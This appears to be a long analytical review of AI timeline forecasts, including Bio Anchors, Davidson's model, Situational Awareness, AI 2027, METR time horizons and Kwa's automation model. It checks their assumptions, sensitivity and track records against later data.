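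Alexander's explanation is that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the big savings there, while many remained to be found at the frontier. The AlexNet test understated progress, although Cotra had worried that a narrow test would exaggerate it.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Correcting each input separately shows how much this one mattered. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year. With algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow about 2.8-fold.

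| Input corrected | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Starting from 2020, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date to about 2033, so Alexander seems right that one bad parameter caused most of the error. But the later estimate of that rate is also uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, which would make Cotra's error considerably larger.

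All four rows assume that the 12 orders of magnitude are correct. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much compute AGI requires is the hard part, and that Kokotajlo improved on the model mainly by discarding the biological anchors and using his own estimates. Alexander tried to test the anchors by arguing that current AIs can already do tasks that take people hours, so a horizon of seconds can't be what separates them from AGI. But he compared METR's time horizon for finished AIs with Cotra's horizon length, which describes training, so his argument leaves the compute requirement mostly untested.

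The demographic forecasts were mostly right about how the age of the American population would change, but wrong about how that would affect prices. Bio Anchors, by contrast, greatly underestimated how fast compute would grow, and we still don't know whether it is right about the link between compute and AI capabilities.

The typical expert forecast has moved from around 2060 to around 2033 in six years, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). On those figures, Cotra's 2020 forecast in Bio Anchors was later than today's typical forecast, but closer to it than the typical expert forecast in 2020.

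### The critics at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought the method was unsound. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that could not be expressed as a multiplier on compute, just as no amount of 1900 engineering would have produced an aeroplane. He also compared Cotra with earlier people who had forecast AI from biology, and invoked "Platt's Law", the joke that AI is always thirty years away, which fits a forecast of 2050 made in 2020. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that the earlier forecasts did little to undermine Cotra's, and that her framework was a tool for thinking about timelines, not a complete forecast.

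Alexander says Yudkowsky was right that the 2050 forecast was too late, but wrong about why. By 2026, no new approach had overturned the relation between compute and capability. Yudkowsky had also argued, however, that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, so 2050 would be too late whether or not existing methods worked quickly. That reasoning has held up well so far, but it doesn't give a date.

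The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander never found this convincing, since every long-range forecast has to assume that some things continue. Nostalgebraist also said briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things," and this criticism turned out to be more important than the main objection.

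Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also noticed that she had used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the halving times of computing prices and algorithms. Her long-run rates imply progress of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would take 30 years to cross a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If the true rate could be half or twice that, the time needed would range from 15 to 60 years. Cotra gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and using a range of growth rates would have raised it. She did let readers change the inputs, but they had to work out which one to change.

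### Davidson's model: two corrections

Davidson used similar growth rates, so much of the same criticism applies to him. In 2025, John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, with advice from Davidson himself. The date for full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. (The starting date of 2040 comes from the settings in the interactive version, whereas Davidson's median with Cotra's requirements was 2043.)

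Alexander attributes this change to Epoch's growth figures, but they account for only part of it. When Crox changed only the growth rates, the model gave late 2034.

Crox also changed the compute requirement. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1% to 10%. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. If AI could already automate 2.5% of tasks, full automation would take much less compute than Davidson thought, and the requirement dropped from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, before Crox allowed for slower growth in compute later in the decade.

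The headline date of 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios for full automation: a central one in 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one in 2026 and a conservative one in 2035. The share of research that AI could automate affected the date more than the growth figures did, even though it was much closer to a guess and the growth figures were based on measurements.

Crox and Alexander also disagree about what the original models assumed. Crox says effective compute grew about 2.5× a year, while Alexander says 3.6×. We can nearly reproduce Crox's number from the interactive model's settings:

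- The world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of that computing used to train AI grows 55%. Together these give about 1.9-fold growth in compute for training.
- Research inputs grow about 19% a year including population growth, and each doubling of inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Software therefore improves about 1.24-fold.

The product is 2.4×, and slowly improving hardware raises it to about 2.5×. This is the rate before AI speeds up research and before investors respond to more capable AI.

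Alexander's 3.6× is harder to trace. He may have averaged over a period that included Cotra's faster early growth. She expected spending to rise about fourfold a year until 2025 and only 1.41-fold a year after that. But he also gives 3.6× as Epoch's estimate of growth in physical compute alone, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7×. The same number may have ended up in both places by accident. Crox's figure has a clearer derivation, and using it makes the original error larger.

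### Half an order of magnitude a year

In the essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. He expected another half an order of magnitude from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as giving AI tools and time to reason. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

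A year later, Nathan Delisle checked these numbers against public data and found them roughly supported. Starting from GPT-4's training run, the compute rule implies about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2025. Delisle's rough estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released that month, was a little over half of that. xAI's Grok 3 was at about two and a half times the rule's value for its date, and a large model that Meta was still training was at less than a fifth. The rule doesn't look absurd, but with errors this large, several other growth rates would pass the same test.

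The evidence for the algorithmic part of the rule is weaker than Delisle's verdict suggests. He estimated that published improvements since GPT-4 had multiplied efficiency by between 3.5 and 10, and converted this into 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. That conversion assumes 15 months had passed since GPT-4, but it had been 27. Correcting this lowers the range to about 0.24 to 0.44, entirely below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But companies keep many of their improvements secret, so the true rate could be higher. Delisle called his estimate for unhobbling "heuristic and unrigorous".

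The industry's total investment kept up with Aschenbrenner's trend better than the largest training clusters did. Four big technology companies planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, although not all of it on AI, against the $300 billion that the trend implied for AI worldwide. The trend also implied a training cluster of about 300,000 advanced chips by mid-2025, but the largest that Delisle could verify had between 100,000 and 150,000.

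Later graders added less evidence than you might expect from how many there were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates the compute rule "on track", but the only support it gives is Delisle's audit, which was then a year old. Its author disclosed running a website devoted to these grades and receiving substantial help from Anthropic's AI, Claude. AI systems also helped grade this forecast about their own progress in *How did Leopold do?* (2026), for which Jamie Harris had Claude do the main analysis and Google's Gemini look for mistakes.

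In Harris's version, revenue was the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best available figure in March was $60 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July. Whether this makes the forecast correct depends on whether it meant one company or several combined. No single company seems to have reached $100 billion on time, since Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September.

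### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives numbers for particular months. It describes AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but later clarified that their median dates had been somewhat later. Events could therefore fall behind the scenario without showing that their forecasts were too early.

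Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, were the first to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
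| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

(The last row comes from Todd.)

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The published graph of METR's time horizon contained an error, so either of two curves could be taken as the scenario's prediction. Progress was slightly ahead of one and a third behind the other.

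Total compute was mostly on pace, but the largest training run may not have been. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5 in the year after it came out. If they were right, capability kept rising quickly in a year when the classic single driver, the size of the largest training run, barely grew.

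In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in its April 2025 scenario. The scenario reaches full coding automation 21 months after publication. At 70% of that pace, this would take 30 months, and at 90% about 23, which puts the milestone between March and October 2027. The team also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, the companies' security was worse than the scenario described, and the public was paying less attention to AI.

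The people who gave these grades have reputations tied to the scenario, although they published results that went against them. Todd also had a stake in the forecasts he scored, which included his own 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months, but his ranking is not an independent check because he used the team's own estimate of 70% to 90%.

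Todd does provide a useful comparison with people who weren't extrapolating compute. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on his panel expected a lower score, but the best AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most of the forecasters he checked, including some with excellent records in geopolitics, had predicted slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had predicted slightly faster progress.

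### The November 2026 reading

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that overall progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a speedup *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

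In February, the same team had listed the speedup of AI research among the measures that lagged behind the scenario. Its August model, using its most aggressive forecaster's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Crox had also underestimated the speedup. His central scenario had the overall pace of AI progress barely increasing before 2028.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, responded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

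Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, Anthropic would be much closer to what the August model expected.

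In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people attributed too much of the acceleration to AI help. METR had found that faster growth in training compute did not explain much of it, but had not ruled out faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He expects growth in experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI help does. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest training run would have missed both the AI help and the added experimental compute.

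## How much the data constrain current AI timeline models

A forecaster can move an AI timeline by several years without new data, by fitting a different curve to the old data or changing one assumption. Such refits and sensitivity tests show how much a predicted date depends on measurements and how much on the forecaster's judgement, but they don't show which date is right.

### How METR measures time horizons

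METR measures time horizons by having AI systems attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

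METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's results:

chance of success = S-curve of [slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length)]

When a task is as long as the AI's time horizon, the two logs cancel and the AI has a 50% chance of success. The slope determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The fit is uncertain for the best AIs because METR has few tasks that they fail. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for the leading models of its time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a time horizon. METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Correcting a mistake in the fitting program lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

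In its own sensitivity tests, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 again, to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Improving Opus 4.6's results to a perfect score on every task shorter than 15 minutes would also have lowered the estimate, to 9 hours. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope gently. Without those failures, the curve would be steeper and would fall to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

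METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set of tasks "nearly saturated" early in the year, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that results above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published a new version in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. AIs did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

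### The doubling time depends on the window

METR fits its trend to the models that were the most capable when they came out. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists 15 of these up to November 2025. Five came out between 2019 and 2023, five in 2024 and five in 2025.

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. Its fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Time Horizons* gives three months for models released in 2025 alone. The table extends each trend from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), two of the milestones used in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

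| Models used | Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 7 months | 27 months | 52 months |
| 2023 onwards | 129 days | 16 months | 31 months |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |

If we extrapolate from METR's February 2026 measurement of Opus 4.6, AI would reach a time horizon of one working year at the end of 2027 on the fastest trend and in mid-2030 on the slowest.

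One reason to trust the recent models more is that Epoch's index, which combines many other tests, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. But *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speedup partly to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which companies could expand very quickly only while it used a small part of their computing power. Estimates from short periods are also unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Adding a few more models and revising the set of tasks later lowered the estimate to about 90 days.

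Forecasters change their dates when these estimates change. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time moves the date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another six months.

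Errors in the task lengths matter less than the choice of window. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying them all by 2.3 would shift the trend by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 129-day rate, without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias that would change the doubling time, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

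The type of task matters much more. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reported that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At 129 days per doubling, a gap that size takes about two years to close.

### Different curves through the same points

Extrapolating from task length assumes that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting curves that allowed the amount to vary, and these predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend, but they saw no reason to assume that much longer tasks would follow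 the same relation as current ones. Most milestones in timeline models involve tasks of those untested lengths.

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models. It fitted far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, and implied that growth would slow after 6 June 2025. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because they had minimized errors in the time horizon itself while METR had minimized errors in its logarithm.

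The sigmoid soon failed on new data. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's turning point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours. Eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR published its result for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of the confidence interval, at about five hours, was above that ceiling.

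Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November results count against it, although the change of tasks makes a precise comparison difficult. Data from the early, steep part of a sigmoid cannot show where it will level off, because that part looks almost exactly like an exponential.

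### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

Outsiders have rarely examined these models in detail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce them, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. One exception was a long 2025 critique by the pseudonymous blogger titotal of the timeline model published with *AI 2027*.

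That model extended METR's trend to the arrival of superhuman coders. Its forecasters gave a lot of weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take another 40.5, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or one second. Once forecasters choose this curve, the measurement that the forecast appears to build on has little influence on the date.

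titotal worked out what the curve implied near its end. With the model's median values, AI would go from tasks that take a person 1,000 years of work to tasks that take 10,000 years in about five weeks. The first tenfold increase takes about 13 months. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since companies could not add much computing power or data in five weeks, and the model already counted AI's help with research separately.

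The model also gave a poor backcast, which is a forecast run backwards to see whether it matches the past. It assumed that the overall pace of progress grows exponentially as AI improves, which implied that past progress was much slower than it was. A commenter suggested a simple repair, which was to let only AI's contribution grow exponentially. If people contribute 90% of today's progress and AI 10%, halving only AI's part at each step back in time leaves the pace at 92.5% of today's after two steps, while halving the whole pace leaves it at 25%.

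titotal also drew several curves that fitted the same few points and led to very different futures. Choosing among them was a matter of judgement, so the calculation added less to the forecasters' judgement than its detail suggested.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that they had explained parts of the model badly. Lifland apologized for a graph that compared new AIs with a simplified curve that the full model had not produced. He agreed that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, and said he had probably tuned them somewhat towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. But he and Kokotajlo maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better model.

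The criticism of the method seems right to us, but it did not show that the date was too early. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 was the better estimate. By November, the forecasts he and his colleagues published suggested that December 2028 was, if anything, too late.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Project replaced the criticized model in December 2025, but the new one is also very sensitive to how the time horizon curve bends. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much the effective compute needed to double the time horizon rises or falls with each doubling. Thomas Kwa, who helped introduce the time horizon, noted for METR in February 2026 that changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

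Suppose the time horizon has to double 11 times, and the next doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, all 11 take 2.1 orders of magnitude. If each takes the same amount, they take 3.3, and if each takes 10% more than the last, they take 5.6. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the wait ranges from about two years to nearly six. Modellers expect compute to grow more slowly in the 2030s, which pushes the later dates back further.

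Kwa built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. It has three equations, which in words are:

- **Growth rate of software efficiency** = research output ÷ (current efficiency raised to a power). The better the software already is, the harder it is to improve.
- **Research output** = (human researchers ÷ share of tasks not yet automated) raised to a power × compute raised to another power. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and those tasks limit the speed.
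- **Share of tasks automated** = an S-curve that rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

The model then repeats a loop, in which better software raises effective compute, AI automates more tasks, and research speeds up.

In Kwa's model, automation speeds up research only modestly. Near the middle of his ranges, the exponent on human researchers is about 0.21 and the exponent on compute is about 0.69. Raising automation from 50% to 90% gives each remaining task five times as many people, but increases research output by only about 40%. One year of compute growth, at Kwa's rate of 2.6-fold, increases it by about 90%. Although the model contains a feedback loop, much of the growth in research output still comes from compute.

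Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions. He ruled out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, never let AI automate every task, and assumed that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. Even so, the median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. (He gives it as both mid-2032 and late 2032.)

A shorter calculation gets close to the same date. Kwa thought AI could automate 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. On his S-curve with a middling steepness, going from the middle of that range to 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, so with compute growth included, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Dividing 6.3 by 1.1 gives 5.7 years, or September 2031. Varying only the steepness in this calculation,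 across his range, gives dates from the start of 2029 to 2034. In his full model, the date reaches 2036 only with the gentlest curves, and goes past 2036 only if the difficulty of improving software also rises unusually fast.

In Kwa's sensitivity test, too, the steepness mattered a lot, along with how quickly software becomes harder to improve. The other parameters had modest effects. His model is much easier to check than one with 33 parameters, but he still had to guess the steepness. With so little past automation to test the model on, he called a backtest "likely not feasible".

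### Three numbers and a date

The AI Futures Project's simplest model needs even fewer inputs. It uses today's coding uplift, the time in which uplift minus one doubles, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's inputs (2× uplift today, 20× needed and five months per doubling), uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today is only 1.2×, the starting value is 0.2, and reaching 19 takes 33 months.

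The starting values in the next table are the low and high ends of the range in METR's study, Kokotajlo's guess, and the latest figure from Anthropic's employees.

| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Wait at 5 months each | Wait at 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2× | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2× | 4.25 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4× | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

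The wait ranges from nine months to almost four years. The final milestone affects the wait much less, even though it seems like the most speculative input. Raising the milestone from 20× to 32×, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months.

The doubling time is also hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The model calculates the doubling time from uplift minus one, so this rise implies a doubling about every two months. It also means that small errors matter a great deal when uplift is close to one. If the first figure had been 1.5×, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far above its long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher who thought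 progress was slower.

### When one forecaster's methods agree

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for time horizons, uplift and revenue without working out what dates they would imply, so the close agreement of the three dates shows that his beliefs about these quantities are consistent. That agreement would be good evidence about the date only if the methods had different errors.

Three equally uncertain estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent estimates. That is 1.5 estimates at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.15 at 0.8. Slow-moving economic data have the same problem of a small effective sample size. Nobody has measured ρ for these methods, but it is probably high because of what they share. Lifland had also looked at results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

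In the first-quarter update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they used the same equations and had seen the same data. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest reason for the gap, outside the model's parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents would get by 2027 or 2028. If changing the method barely moves the date but changing the forecaster moves it by two years, the agreement between methods mostly reflects the forecaster's judgment.

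Kokotajlo noticed that a fourth method also fitted. If events continued at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. But he co-wrote that scenario, so this check also starts from his earlier views. Averaging forecasts of share returns has helped because the forecasts used many different drivers and their errors partly cancelled out. The AI forecasters could get closer to that by having different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's results.

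### A correction borrowed from finance

Traders have a related problem, because someone who tests 200 strategies and reports the best one will have a record that is partly luck. In his self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026), who builds trading systems, adapts finance's corrections for this problem to AI forecasts. His method widens a forecast's confidence interval to allow for the versions that the forecaster might have tried. Before doing the calculation, he publicly predicted that it would widen the interval around Aschenbrenner's forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, which would widen a four-year interval to about five years instead of the more than nine he expected. Saks reports the failure at the front of the book and blames his own overconfidence, not the method. That is reasonable, but his prediction only tested his intuition about a calculation.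 To test the method, he would have to check whether the wider intervals contain the true outcome more often. He also admits that forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and that the original corrections assume independent observations from a stable process, which AI progress is not.

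## Forces that a compute-only forecast leaves out

AI companies have increased their computing power, improved their methods, hired more researchers and raised more money over the same years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past progress. Because these factors rose together, the historical record can't show how much each one contributed.

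Leaving out these forces matters as soon as compute or one of them changes pace. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. Suppose compute growth now drops from fourfold to twofold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, while companies keep hiring researchers at the same rate as before.

| Assumed cause of past growth in time horizons | New doubling time |
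|---|---|
| Compute only | 14 months |
| Half compute, half research staff | About 9 months |
| Research staff only | 7 months |

All three explanations fit the past equally well. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't settle which is right, because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate productivity. The resulting figure can also include the effects of better data, more skilled staff and anything else that nobody measured separately.

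### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a slowdown would do if compute were the ultimate cause of all the progress. They assume that an AI's time horizon depends on effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, this gives:

growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

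Here k measures how strongly time horizons respond to effective compute. They also assume that companies improve algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for experiments is the only thing that limits how fast they do it. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, while more compute allows more experiments. These two effects come into balance within months, and algorithmic efficiency then grows at r times the rate of experimental compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the equation becomes:

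growth in time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so k, the ratio of the time-horizon growth rate to the compute growth rate, must have been constant over those years. If k stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods for every model size, so compute varied while algorithms did not. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. After adjustments, including one for how efficiently the developers had used their compute, a single slope explained about 95% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The evidence is useful but covers only two families. Many of the time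 horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

They then applied the equation to OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs, in which compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If gains do level off at larger scales, the delays are longer still, and a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

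All of this relies on the assumption that a shortage of research labour, human or AI, does not hold back algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. They also tried a version that includes research staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

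The answer changes a lot if AI can do the work of research staff. With their values for OpenAI, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would keep time horizons on the old trend even if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year. No company could hire people that fast, but AI might supply the labour. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, so a constant budget soon pays for many more copies of the same AI.

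### How far better methods depend on compute

More researchers may not help much if they have to wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated whether research labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the main version, the two were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed supply of chips. In the alternative, which took into account that experiments have to grow with the leading AI models, labour and compute were strong complements, so extra researchers added almost nothing without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle the question. The paper's researchers hope to run randomized trials, which could separate the effects of labour and compute when historical data cannot.

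A company may also need large training runs to benefit from an idea it already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traced most of the efficiency gains it measured to methods that help large models more than small ones. It estimates that better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands for developers with the most compute, and by far less for smaller developers. A valuable method can also look only slightly better in a small experiment, so a shortage of compute might keep researchers from recognizing it.

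*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of this dependence, in which better algorithms multiply capability only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, improving algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. But the paper also notes that companies may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale. Nobody knows how well they would do, because compute has grown throughout the period we have data for.

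Models based on effective compute usually treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges this as a limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, leaves testing this assumption to future work.

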